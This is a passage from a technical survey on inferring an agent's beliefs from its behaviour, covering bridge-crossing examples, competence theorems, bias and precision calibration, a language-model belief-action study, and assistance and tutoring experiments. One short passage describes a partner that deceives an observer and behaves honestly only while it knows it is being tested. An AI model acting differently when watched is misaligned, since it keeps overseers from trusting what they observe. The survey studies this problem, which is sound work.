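Repetition is essential to the method. Suppose the learner could set only goals of the form "be in one of these places after your next action". An agent can do this perfectly if it knows only which action is most likely to succeed. If it takes the road, it may think the road works with probability 0.9 and the bridge with probability 0.8, or that the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1, or that they are equal, in which case it picked one arbitrarily. Richens and colleagues base their proof on this last case. If every action has the same effects, every policy is optimal whatever the probabilities are, so even a complete record of the agent's choices doesn't constrain any single probability.

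In the original bridge example, single trips did reveal a belief, but the learner could compare the bridge's risk with a known penalty for taking the road, and it knew how the partner's choice probabilities depended on the difference. In the ten-crossing bet, the partner compares one number of slips with another, so the learner needs no outside reference for comparison.

### Agents that fail completely on some goals

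Richens and colleagues tested the procedure on agents that did not meet the competence condition. They randomly generated an environment with 20 states and five actions, each with at most five possible outcomes. Each agent learned a model from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, then planned optimally on it. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience. Every agent had a failure rate of 1 on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing for these agents.

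The learner still recovered the dynamics fairly well. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, its average error fell from 0.066 with the shortest goals to 0.031 with the longest. For agents with only 500 steps, it fell from 0.171 to 0.155, and nearly all of that improvement came from the first increases in goal length.

The remaining error in the learner's estimates probably came from the agents' own ignorance of the environment. Each agent planned perfectly on what it had learned, so longer goals should reveal its model more accurately, including the model's mistakes. With 100 combinations of state and action, 10,000 steps give about 100 observations of each. If an outcome has a probability of 0.2, its frequency is off by about 0.03 on average in 100 observations and by about 0.13 in five. These figures are close to the errors at which the learner's estimates levelled off, though Richens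 and colleagues do not report how far the estimates were from the agents' own models.

### Real dynamics or believed dynamics

The competence assumption fails for a misinformed partner. Suppose a crossing fails with probability 0.1 but the traveller believes the probability is 0.5. At k = 4, the traveller bets on more than four slips in ten crossings. That bet wins with probability 0.002, while the opposite bet wins with probability 0.998. The traveller's failure rate is therefore about 0.998, and the error bound exceeds 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee. The procedure would still return 0.5, which is the traveller's belief rather than the bridge's real failure probability.

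Richens and colleagues cover this case with a variant for agents that are nearly optimal according to their own model, and it has the same error bound. They point out that the variant requires less of the agent than older results, such as Leonard Savage's, which derive beliefs from an agent's preferences over all its options. But it still assumes that the agent has a model and plans well with it.

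The two assumptions also differ in how easily a learner can check them. The learner can measure competence by counting how often the partner achieves its goals, but it can't directly measure how well the partner plans, because it doesn't know the model the partner is planning with. It could look for inconsistencies, such as a partner that switches hands back and forth as k rises, or estimated probabilities for one action's outcomes that don't add up to about 1.

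A systematic mistake can pass both checks. For example, a person may correctly believe that each crossing fails with probability 0.1 but forget that the risk accumulates, and so judge ten crossings as if they were one. This person always bets on no slips, so the learner wrongly concludes that they think slipping is impossible.

Even for a competent agent, the theorem shows only that its policy contains enough information to reconstruct the dynamics, not that the agent uses a model to plan. The method needs no access to the agent's internal workings, so a learner could apply it to an AI system whose developer keeps those private, as long as the system accepts goals of this kind.

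### Simpler goals, random choices and hidden states

"At most five slips in ten crossings" is a complicated goal, because 638 sequences of slips and safe crossings satisfy it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that goals with only two permitted sequences are enough to recover the model. Richens and colleagues had already used goals of this type in their experiments because such goals are easier to implement.

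For example, the traveller can bet either that it will slip on its next crossing or that it will cross safely s times in a row. If it believes the slip probability is 0.1, it gives a run of 21 safe crossings a probability of 0.109 and a run of 22 a probability of 0.098. It therefore bets on the safe run when s is 21 and on the slip when s is 22, and the learner can infer that its belief lies between 0.099 and 0.103. A traveller that believes the slip probability is 0.5 bets on the slip as soon as the run is longer than one crossing. For a deterministic agent with a failure rate below one half, Cifuentes proves that the error of a method like this shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

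The estimate is this accurate only if the traveller notices the difference between 0.098 and 0.1. If it chose soft-optimally with a precision of 1 and a win were worth 10 points, it would pick the better bet only 50.4 per cent of the time at the switch point. With such a partner, the learner would have to repeat each question many times and fit the choice probabilities, as in the passive methods.

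Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. The learner then looks for the point where the agent becomes more likely to pick the other bet. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets always achieves at least half the best possible success rate while revealing nothing. The guarantee is weaker for agents that choose at random. With P at 0.5, δ at 0.1 and 25 crossings, the largest possible error is 0.19 instead of 0.105.

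The same guarantee holds if the agent sees only part of the environment, or even nothing at all. A blindfolded traveller may not know where the bridge is or whether it has slipped, but the goals have no time limit, so by moving at random it will eventually reach the bridge as often as it needs to. To succeed as often as possible, it only has to pick the right bet at the start, which requires knowing the slip probability.

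This result relies on the learner stating the goals in terms of what really happens. If the goal is to feel a slip rather than to slip, a traveller that can't feel anything can be optimal without knowing anything about the bridge. Cifuentes also notes that the result might not hold if there is a penalty for taking too long. A human partner would certainly care about time.

### Checking one transition at a time

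Few agents are competent at everything. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if a suboptimal agent chooses deterministically from its goal and current state alone, then for any limit below 1, its failure rate exceeds that limit on some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls can multiply. For example, an agent that is 1 per cent less reliable than the best one at each of 500 steps completes all 500 less than 1 per cent as often. Richens and colleagues' proof needs competence on only a small set of goals, but an agent can fall short on those too.

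Lu and colleagues therefore test each transition separately. They offer bets on exactly r slips against exactly r + 1 slips. With ten crossings, a traveller prefers the higher number if it believes the slip probability is above (r + 1)/11, so its choices place the belief in an interval 1/11 wide. A positive failure rate widens the interval. If the real probability lies inside it, the learner certifies the transition, and the estimate is then wrong by at most

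1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With P at 0.5, δ at 0.1 and n at 51, this comes to 0.043, compared with 0.105 for the original bound. The second term does not shrink as goals get deeper, so the original bound is tighter for very deep goals.

To certify a transition, the learner must know its real probability or have a good estimate of it. The test therefore suits a learner who knows the environment and wants to find out which parts of it the partner understands, but it can't be used to learn how an unfamiliar environment works. Lu and colleagues tried this in a 625-cell maze, using an agent that planned with an incomplete model learned from experience. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent collected the key and reached the door by a nearly optimal path. When they put a pen and paper at uncertified transitions, it moved erratically and often got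 stuck in loops.

Lu and colleagues built the agent in that experiment to plan optimally on its model, so its errors came from the model. In general, they make no claim about uncertified transitions, since poor performance there may come from bad planning or a wrong model. They also prove that if a policy fails on a set of goals, the learner can always construct a false model of the environment in which the same policy looks competent. The partner may believe this model, but the construction works for any failing policy, including one that isn't based on any belief.

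### Changing the environment instead of the goal

In an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024), the goal stays fixed and the environment changes. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) explains the theorem with an agent that chooses between two treatments for a patient. A hidden condition determines which treatment works. The learner varies the probability of that condition, tells the agent each value, and notes the value at which the agent switches treatments.

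Suppose treatment A can work only in patients with the condition and treatment B only in those without it. If the agent switches to A once 40 per cent of patients have the condition, it must think that 0.4 times A's success rate equals 0.6 times B's. It therefore believes that A is 1.5 times as likely to work in patients with the condition as B is in patients without it. Other interventions give more equations. For this method to work, the learner must know the agent's goal, and the agent's decision must not affect the conditions on which success depends.

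Changing the environment can also reveal beliefs about causes that changing the goals cannot. If two features of the environment always change together, an agent can achieve every goal without knowing which one causes the other. It needs to know this only when somebody interferes with one of them.

### Choosing the most informative task

These procedures require very consistent agents and many questions. With a human partner, a learner might instead keep the ordinary model of noisy choice and pick each time the task likely to reveal the most. Bayesian experimental design does this by choosing the experiment with the largest expected information gain, which is the average reduction in the learner's uncertainty. The gain is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities.

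Suppose the learner in the original bridge example can choose the prize. The learner starts with even odds on the two beliefs, and the choice precision is 1.

| Prize | Probability of taking the road if the partner believes 0.1 | If the partner believes 0.5 | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| 15 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| 40 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.15 |

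If the prize is small, both kinds of partner usually take the bridge, and if it is very large, both usually take the road. The most informative of these four prizes is 15. The best prize depends on the learner's current beliefs, so the learner should recalculate it after each trip. It also depends on what the learner already knows. If the cost of the road were unknown, the learner would need trips for different prizes, including some that look uninformative here.

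*Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) applies this approach to tasks that involve a series of decisions. Its method learns in advance to infer, from behaviour, parameters that describe how a person plans with limited mental resources. It also learns to predict how informative an environment will be, which avoids a full calculation for every candidate environment. The method does not infer what the person believes about how the environment works. A learner trying to infer those beliefs would need to estimate the planning parameters too, because a person who plans only a few steps ahead may make the same choices as one who is wrong about what lies further on.

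## Partners who plan badly, learn, or act for an observer

Most of the methods so far assume that the partner plans competently, has fixed beliefs, and acts only for the task's reward. Real partners can violate each assumption. When they do, a learner that can explain unexpected behavior only by false beliefs will usually still infer a belief, because beliefs are the only part of its model that can change to fit the data.

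### Overestimating how carefully the partner chooses

In the bridge example, we assumed a choice precision of 1 and concluded from two road choices that the partner believes the slip probability is 0.5, with probability 0.98. If the partner's precision is really 0.25, the same two choices justify a probability of only 0.73, because each multiplies the odds by about 1.6 instead of 7.4.

More data will not correct the mistake. A traveller who believes the slip probability is 0.5 and has a precision of 0.25 takes the road on 62 per cent of trips. A learner that assumes a precision of 1 and considers every possible slip probability will settle on 0.35, which fits that rate exactly. The error appears only when the prize changes. For a prize of 2, the learner expects the traveller to take the road on 9 per cent of trips, but the traveller takes it on 38 per cent. If the learner knows the rewards,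 trips for two prizes are enough to estimate both the belief and the precision.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, recommend this kind of calibration for learners that infer rewards. Their simulated people gave demonstrations in small grids, compared pairs of paths, or stopped a robot partway. The learner first estimated each person's precision from five pieces of feedback on each of four tasks with known rewards. When people chose very noisily, using this estimate worked much better than assuming a precision of 1, and about as well as knowing the true precision.

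Ghosal and colleagues also find that overestimating precision does more harm than underestimating it, so they advise guessing low. When a person makes a mistake, its probability under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed precision rises, which makes the true reward look less plausible. If the person makes no mistakes, the true reward remains among the best explanations at any assumed precision.

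This advice suits a learner deciding between 0.1 and 0.5, because it would only learn more slowly. It is riskier for a learner that considers every possible belief. Suppose the traveller believes the slip probability is 0.5 and has a precision of 1, but the learner assumes a precision of 0.25. The traveller takes the road on 88 per cent of trips, which is more often than a precision of 0.25 can explain under any believed slip probability. The learner's best estimate is then that the traveller believes it is certain to slip.

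Precision also depends on what the person is doing. Comparing two finished paths may be much easier than steering along one, so Ghosal and colleagues estimate precision separately for each kind of feedback. For the same reason, calibration tasks should be about as difficult as the tasks of interest.

If calibration is impossible, the learner can try to estimate precision from the demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) gives each demonstrator a precision and a personal deviation from a shared reward, and more precise demonstrators count for more in the estimate of that shared reward. However, a demonstrator's behaviour depends only on the precision multiplied by the personal reward, so the data alone cannot separate the two. The method also assumes that everyone plans with the real dynamics, so it has to attribute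 the effects of any false belief to an odd reward or a low precision.

### Short-sighted and biased planning

A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) use this example in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* to show how assuming the wrong bias can lead a learner to the wrong conclusion. The student underestimated how long writing would take, but a learner that assumes the student overvalues immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

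The opposite mistake is to infer a false belief when the partner just didn't plan far enough ahead. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) describe a person crossing a grid of ice and holes who looks at most four steps ahead, and so walks to a small reward nearby without considering a larger one further away. A learner that assumes long-range planning with some noise will infer that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. If the learner is given the value of both rewards and infers beliefs instead, it will infer that the person thinks the way to the large reward is dangerous.

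Starting the person closer to the large reward can distinguish between these explanations. A short-sighted person will head for it once it is within four steps, while a person who fears a particular patch of ice will still avoid that patch.

Chan and colleagues simulate eight kinds of irrationality by changing one part of the value calculation at a time. One of them, pessimism, makes the partner's beliefs depend on the reward. The pessimist multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(ωv), where v is the outcome's value and ω is negative, and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. In the bridge example, suppose the real slip probability is 0.1 and ω is −0.2. The pessimist then acts as if the slip probability were 0.45 when the prize is 10 and 0.23 when the prize is 5.

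This violates Reddy and colleagues' assumption that one set of beliefs covers every task. A learner that makes this assumption will estimate a value between the two figures. It can detect the problem by fitting the data for each prize separately and checking whether the estimated slip probability rises with the prize.

Chan and colleagues tested how much a wrong planning model harms reward inference by having a learner infer the rewards of these simulated people in small random environments and in a driving simulator. A learner that treated a biased person as merely noisy could do worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. A learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed noise.

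A bias can make behaviour more informative if the learner models it correctly. In the driving task, simulated drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all four possible rewards, so watching them removed only 0.3 per cent of the learner's uncertainty about the reward. Drivers who planned three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and watching them removed half of that uncertainty. The learner knew how far ahead the drivers planned and was inferring only their rewards.

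Shah and colleagues tried to learn how people plan instead of assuming it. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that behaviour alone cannot reveal how a person plans, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and that the learner knows the rewards on some of them. They trained a neural network to reproduce a simulated person's choices in 7,000 grids with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 more. Across twelve kinds of simulated people, acting on the inferred rewards earned an average of 89.5 per cent of the possible total. The average was 79.7 per cent when the same kind of network was trained to imitate a noisy planner instead, and 67.0 per cent when it was trained to imitate a perfect one.

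However, the network planned only approximately. When the simulated person was optimal, the learned planner earned 86.9 per cent and an exact planning calculation earned 98.1 per cent. The exact calculation also earned 97.5 per cent when the person was overconfident about where each move would lead, although it did not account for this false belief. Shah and colleagues suggest that a learner can do well in these grids just by identifying the best square, and an overconfident person may still get there. But when an otherwise optimal person chose noisily, the exact calculation earned only 8.7 per cent, while the learned planner earned 91.4 per cent.

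### Partners who learn

Suppose a traveller takes the road on five trips and then the bridge on five. A learner that assumes the traveller's belief is fixed will estimate that the traveller believes the slip probability is 0.3, although that belief may have started at 0.5 and ended at 0.1. Fitting the early and late trips separately would reveal the change.

If the partner can learn, the learner can no longer ignore what happened on each trip. Suppose the traveller holds its belief of 0.5 as firmly as if it had slipped on one of two earlier crossings. One safe crossing lowers the belief to 1 in 3, and a second lowers it to 1 in 4, which makes the bridge the better choice. A traveller who always takes the road never gets this evidence, so its false belief can persist.

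Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, infer how the partner's beliefs change. If θₜ stands for the partner's beliefs at time t, they write

θₜ₊₁ = f(θ₀, everything the partner has done and seen)

and look for the starting belief θ₀ and the learning rule f that make the partner's actions most probable. They do not assume that people update by Bayes' rule. Instead, they represent f with a transformer, a type of neural network suited to sequences.

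The partner's belief may change at every step, so the learner would have to solve a new planning problem each time. Tian and colleagues avoid most of this work by approximating the dynamics as linear and the reward as quadratic, which gives a formula for the partner's policy. The approximation limits which beliefs the model can represent.

They tested the method on simulated people who learned to control a lunar lander and a robot arm. Some adjusted their beliefs a little after every observation, and others adjusted only after a large enough surprise. The model's estimates of their beliefs became more accurate as its fit to their actions improved.

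Tian and colleagues assume that people act on their current beliefs and do not experiment. Under this assumption, a traveller who crosses a bridge just to find out how slippery it is would seem to trust it. One sign of experimentation is that the traveller tries the bridge early and stops after learning enough.

Other work on changing partners focuses on rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) estimates an agent's successive policies while it is still learning and uses them to infer its reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) tracks a reward that jumps at unknown times, using a constant step size so the estimate keeps responding to new data. If the partner's beliefs change instead, a learner that tracks only rewards will misinterpret this as a change in what the partner wants.

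### Partners who teach or mislead

A guide who believes the slip probability is 0.1 may take the road anyway, to teach a child to stay off the bridge. If setting this example is worth 4 points, the guide values the road at 10 and the bridge at 8. A learner that overlooks the child will conclude that the guide is probably afraid of slipping.

Tian and colleagues built a robot that teaches in a similar way. Ten participants moved a robot arm by pointing at a webcam, and the software made the arm drift to one side. The robot could modify their commands. Its reward was higher when a participant's estimated beliefs were closer to the real dynamics and when it intervened less. It used a model fitted to twelve other people to predict how participants would learn. The robot began by exaggerating the drift. Participants' commands were significantly closer to the best ones with this teaching than without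 it, although nobody could directly measure their beliefs about the arm.

An observer who thought the robot was only trying to follow the path would conclude that the robot misunderstood the arm. To avoid this error, the learner needs to model the partner's reward as depending on what someone else believes. The same kind of reward describes deception if the partner wants that belief to be false.

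In the bridge example, a traveller who believes 0.1 can deceive the learner by taking the road as if it believed 0.5, but it loses 2 points on each trip. If the learner multiplies all the payoffs by ten, the traveller loses 20 points a trip. A partner with enough to gain will still deceive the learner, and one that knows about the test may behave honestly only while the payoffs are large. Observing the partner when it thinks nobody is watching would be a better test, if the learner can arrange that.

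### Beliefs the learner never considered

As in the first bridge example, a learner that considers only 0.1 and 0.5 will become almost certain of 0.5 if the traveller believes 0.9. But a traveller who believed 0.5 would have only about a 2 per cent chance of taking the road 30 times in a row. The learner can notice the problem by checking how well its best candidate predicts the data, as well as comparing it with the others.

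Adding more slip probabilities would solve this problem, but would not help if the traveller thinks the bridge is slippery only in the rain. Suppose it believes the slip probability is 0.5 on wet days and 0.1 on dry days, and half the days are wet. A learner that ignores the weather will estimate 0.3. Its model will match the overall share of trips by road but be wrong about every day, wet or dry. Because the errors vary with the weather, the learner can see that its model needs to include weather.

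### Whether a language model acts on its apparent beliefs

A learner can usually check what it infers about a person's beliefs only against more of that person's behaviour, but researchers can also question a language model and examine its internal activity. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did both in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a 9 by 9 grid. The model received the whole grid at every step, and the data covered 200 attempts and 3,194 decisions.

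The researchers estimated the model's beliefs about its situation using probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from its internal activity. They inferred how much the model valued each state from its actions. The belief-action gap is the difference in expected value, under these estimated beliefs and values, between the best action and the one the model chose.

| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
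|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Uncertainty in the decoded beliefs (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |
| Accuracy in predicting actions in unseen states | 29.2% | 45.2% |

The model's actions fitted its decoded beliefs better after reasoning, even though those beliefs were less precise. The size of the improvement is hard to interpret because the researchers estimated what the model valued separately before and after reasoning, and neither set of estimates predicted its actions well. Errors in these estimates may therefore explain some of the apparent mismatch between actions and beliefs. The mismatch still shrank after reasoning when the researchers repeated the analysis with other choice precisions.

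The clearest mismatches were three decisions in which the model walked into a wall. When the researchers asked about the same grid, the model correctly answered that the direction was blocked. Inverse planning would normally infer from such a move that the model thought the way was open. However, the model answered these questions in a separate run, so it may not have used that knowledge when it chose the move.

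The researchers also asked about the model's beliefs at different points in its reasoning. Its preferred action changed 682 times in this sample, but only 14 of those changes coincided with any of its six answers about the current state switching between right and wrong. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good action to a worse one, all six answers remained correct. Those 66 errors are unlikely to come from false beliefs about anything the six questions covered.

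The model's written reasoning had a stronger influence on its actions. When the researchers replaced it with part of the reasoning from another decision, the model gave the action from that decision an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and its original action 0.13 to 0.17. Adjusting the model's internal activity in the direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6 per cent of cases, no more often than a random adjustment did.

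This model therefore acted only partly on what it appeared to believe. Larger models may be more consistent. The questions were mostly about the current state, although some were about what would happen after each move. A learner working with a language model should compare its statements, probe results and the beliefs suggested by its actions, because these can differ.

### Predicting behaviour without modelling how the partner plans

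A neural predictor avoids many of these assumptions by learning from examples. ToMnet, which Rabinowitz and colleagues introduced in 2018, predicts what an agent will do next from its past behaviour. It needs no formula for how agents plan, but it summarises each agent as a list of numbers that do not separate beliefs from desires. The summary therefore contains no explicit belief that a user could change to see what the agent would do if it knew the truth.

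*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* uses a neural network that keeps a separate estimate of which places a simulated pedestrian believes are open. The model combines this estimate with the pedestrian's current path and an estimate of its preferences to predict where it is going. Users can mark a place as closed in the belief estimate and rerun the prediction.

The network infers these beliefs partly by comparing long-term habits with recent trips. A pedestrian that stops going to a café it used to visit may think the café has closed. A real person might instead have tired of the place, but the simulation keeps preferences fixed. The simulation also assumes that pedestrians take nearly the shortest route to their goal. An inverse-planning model makes the same assumption, and the researchers treat its performance as an approximate upper limit on how well any method could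 predict goals in the simulation.

### Checks on an inferred belief

Predicting behaviour on new tasks is a useful check, but it can be misleading. Shah and colleagues tested their methods on grids with the same rewards but different walls. The method that best predicted an optimal person's actions got 72.4 per cent of them right, but acting on the rewards it had inferred earned only 2.6 per cent of the possible total. The exact planner predicted only 25.7 per cent of the actions, but acting on its inferred rewards earned 98.1 per cent. Many squares had several equally good actions, which made high accuracy difficult. Even so, errors in the inferred reward and the planner can cancel out as long as the true rewards stay the same. A stricter test would use new tasks with different, known rewards.

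The learner should also test whether the partner could know the real dynamics but choose carelessly. Suppose the real slip probability is 0.1 and the traveller takes the road on 40 per cent of trips for a prize of 10. A false belief of 0.26 with a precision of 1 and the correct belief with a precision of 0.2 both fit this rate exactly. For a prize of 2, the false belief predicts the road on 8 per cent of trips, while carelessness predicts 36 per cent. If the traveller consistently takes the road more than half the time for the prize of 10, carelessness alone cannot explain it, because the road is the worse option at the real slip probability and soft-optimal choice never picks the worse option more often than the better one. The learner would still have to consider short-sighted planning or, in a fast game such as Lunar Lander, slow reactions.

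Finally, the learner can repeat the inference with different assumed precisions. The table shows the results for the bridge example with a prize of 10. In the middle column, the learner starts with even odds between slip probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5. In the last column, the learner considers every slip probability and uses a long record in which the traveller takes the road on 62 per cent of trips.

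| Assumed precision | Probability of 0.5 after two road choices | Slip probability that best fits the long record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.33 |

For every precision in the table, the learner infers from the long record that the traveller believes the slip probability is above 0.3, the point at which the road and the bridge are equally good. If the real probability is 0.1 and the rest of the learner's model is right, the learner can conclude without knowing the precision that the traveller overestimates the danger, but it cannot tell by how much.

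## Assisting a partner, correcting it, or learning from it

A learner that has worked out a partner's false belief can sometimes help without saying anything. For example, when the user in the scrambled grid presses "left" expecting to move up, a learner that controls what the buttons do can move the user up.

Reddy and colleagues call this internal-to-real dynamics transfer. It is a form of shared autonomy, in which a person and a program control something together. When the partner takes action a_p, the learner uses the fitted believed dynamics to predict which next state the partner expects. It then executes the action a* whose real effect comes closest:

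a* = argmin Σ B(s′ | s, a_p) × log [B(s′ | s, a_p) / T(s′ | s, a)]

The sum runs over the possible next states, and argmin picks the available action a that makes the sum smallest. This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero if they are the same. Suppose the partner presses a button that it believes moves a cart forward with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it where it is. One real action moves the cart forward with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.5. The divergences are 0.04 and 0.37, so the learner executes the first.

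While assisting, the learner doesn't need to know the partner's goal. Reddy and colleagues point out that earlier methods of shared autonomy need either a description of the task or feedback from the user, such as rewards. Their method needs known rewards only beforehand, when the learner is inferring the partner's beliefs.

In the point-mass environment, the formula gives no answer if taken literally, because no real key press leads to the next state the user expects and the divergence is therefore infinite for every key. Reddy and colleagues report that the assisted user tended to move straight to the target instead of oscillating around it, so their program must have used a looser measure of similarity. The choice of measure matters because a key press does not change the mass's position until the following step, so a learner that compared only positions one step ahead would rate all four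 keys equally.

Transfer corrects the effect of an action but not the choice behind it. A traveller who believes the bridge's slip probability is 0.5 takes the road and expects to arrive by road. The real action that best matches this expectation is taking the road, so the learner changes nothing. If the real probability is 0.1, the traveller keeps losing 2 points per trip. To prevent this, the learner would have to infer the traveller's reward and choose the route for the traveller, or change the traveller's belief.

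### The Lunar Lander study

Reddy and colleagues tested transfer with people playing Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The flags could be at any of nine sites, and the learner treated each site as a separate task. Its assumed reward included a large bonus for landing between the flags, a large penalty for crashing or flying out of bounds, and smaller penalties for speed, tilt and moving away from the site.

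Twelve people took part, with an average age of 24. They read the rules, practised for 9 to 18 attempts, and then played 45 attempts with assistance and 45 without. The researchers varied the order so that improvement with practice would not favour either condition.

Seven numbers control the game's physics, including engine power and game speed. The learner could simulate the physics but had no formula for them, so it drew 100 random settings of the seven numbers and inferred how much probability to give each. Game speed mattered much more than the other six, and the researchers then searched over it alone. The speed that best explained the participants' actions was slower than the real one. In a slower game, the forces are smaller and the craft moves less between decisions. This fits how the participants flew, since they acted as though they underestimated gravity and often hit the ground.

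Some participants played with assistance first, before the learner had any data on their unassisted play. The learner therefore assisted each participant using a model fitted to the unassisted attempts of all earlier participants. Afterwards, the researchers fitted a model to each participant's own attempts and checked that it was the same as the shared one. The study is evidence that one shared estimate can help many people, and it did not require detecting differences between them.

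With assistance, participants succeeded more often, F(1, 11) = 109.58, and crashed less often, F(1, 11) = 126.33, with p below 0.0001 for both. Each of the 12 participants played in both conditions, and on both measures the average change was at least three times the standard deviation of the changes across participants.

Participants also rated ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

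| Statement | Unassisted | Assisted | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I enjoyed playing the game | 3.92 | 5.92 | < 0.001 |
| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 | < 0.0001 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 | < 0.001 |
| I didn't fly out of bounds | 1.67 | 3.08 | < 0.05 |
| I didn't run out of time | 5.17 | 6.17 | > 0.05 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 | < 0.001 |
| I understood how to complete the task | 6.42 | 6.75 | < 0.05 |
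| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 | < 0.01 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 | > 0.05 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 | < 0.01 |

Without assistance, participants tended to agree that the game carried out their actions but not that it carried out their intended actions. Assistance raised the rating for intended actions by 2.5 points. The rating for actions did not fall, even though the program could now replace what participants pressed. Even with assistance, the average response to "I didn't crash" was still on the side of disagreement.

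### False beliefs or slow reactions

The study does not establish that the players misunderstood the physics. A reviewer of the paper by Reddy and colleagues asked whether bad play in the scrambled grid might come only from failing to choose the right action in real time. The answer there is simple, because the researchers had given the simulated users their false beliefs. The question is much harder for Lunar Lander, because a player who understands the physics but reacts late fires the engine at about the moment that would suit a slower game, so the learner will infer that the player believes the game is slower.

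With assistance, the craft also moved 30 per cent more slowly on average, and participants took 84 actions per minute instead of 18. The slower craft may have helped by giving them more time to decide what to press. The speed at which they could press buttons was evidently not what limited them when unassisted, since they pressed much faster with assistance.

Reddy and colleagues raise the possibility that people know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified model, because planning with the real one takes too much thought. The "belief" that the learner infers would then be a planning shortcut, and the person would deny believing it if asked.

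The distinction may not matter much for assistance, as long as the assistance works, but it matters a great deal for correcting the player. Telling someone how fast the game runs is useless if they already know and can't keep up.

To separate the explanations, the researchers could pause the game and ask players where the craft will be in one second, or let them choose each action with the game stopped. If players still acted as though the game were slow, reaction time could not be the reason. The study also compared assistance only with no assistance. A program that damped the craft's motion might also have helped, without any model of what players believe. Another reviewer suggested adding a different task, such as hovering, to test whether the inferred dynamics explain how people play when the goal changes.

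### Diagnosing a student's misconceptions

Transfer can also preserve a false belief. While it is on, the system behaves roughly as the partner expects, so the partner sees little that contradicts the belief. In Lunar Lander, assisted participants felt they understood the physics better, although the physics had not changed. A teacher would instead want to find and remove the misconception.

Rafferty and colleagues tested whether a learner could find such misconceptions by having 25 people work out how to control a spaceship with unfamiliar buttons. Participants knew that each button either usually moved the ship in one direction or moved it in a random direction. They alternated between trying out buttons and planning flights, in which they had to enter a whole series of presses to take the ship to a given place. They could also choose from a menu what they thought each button did, so the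 researchers could compare the inferred beliefs with the stated ones. The belief that the learner rated most probable matched the stated belief in 73 per cent of flight plans. When the presses were consistent with several beliefs, the learner tended to give those beliefs similar probabilities.

*Inferring learners knowledge from their actions* reports that human observers do about as well, and also demonstrates feedback in real time. *Applying Probabilistic Models for Knowledge Diagnosis and Educational Game Design*, a dissertation on the same framework, reports that feedback based on the inferred beliefs helped people learn more efficiently.

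Rafferty and colleagues also applied the method to an existing educational game, which 127 students from seven schools played in class or at home. Each student controlled a microbe and bought mitochondria and chloroplasts to help it survive. The researchers used purchases on a level that introduced sunlight to infer how many of each a student thought best. These estimates predicted how well students did on a later test of the material (p < 0.001 for mitochondria and p < 0.01 for chloroplasts). Students who seemed to favour moderate numbers had the highest average ability, as expected, since the microbe needs both but too many waste resources. Nobody asked the students which numbers they thought best, so this check is less direct than the one in the spaceship experiment.

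Algebra is a more ordinary subject for diagnosis. Suppose a student solving 3(x + 2) = 12 writes 3x + 2 = 12 and then correctly works out that x is 10/3. The only mistake was to multiply just the first term in the brackets by 3. If each partly solved equation is a state and each step an action, every step was sensible given the student's false belief about dynamics, namely about which equation follows when the brackets are removed.

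*Using Inverse Planning for Personalized Feedback* (Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths, 2016) used this idea to choose lessons. Its learner estimated a student's proficiency in five skills: moving terms across the equals sign, dividing by a coefficient, removing brackets, combining terms, and arithmetic. It also estimated each student's choice precision, so that taking roundabout steps or giving up would not necessarily be treated as misunderstanding the rules. The learner's starting assumption favoured correct understanding, and it moved away from that assumption only when a student's steps gave evidence against it.

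Of 200 people recruited online, 164 completed three sessions on different days. In the first session, participants solved 24 equations and answered 12 multiple-choice questions. In the second, some participants practised the skill that the learning algorithm estimated to be their weakest, and the others practised one of the five skills chosen at random. Each lesson consisted of a short video, 12 exercises on the skill and 12 general problems. The third session repeated the tests with new numbers.

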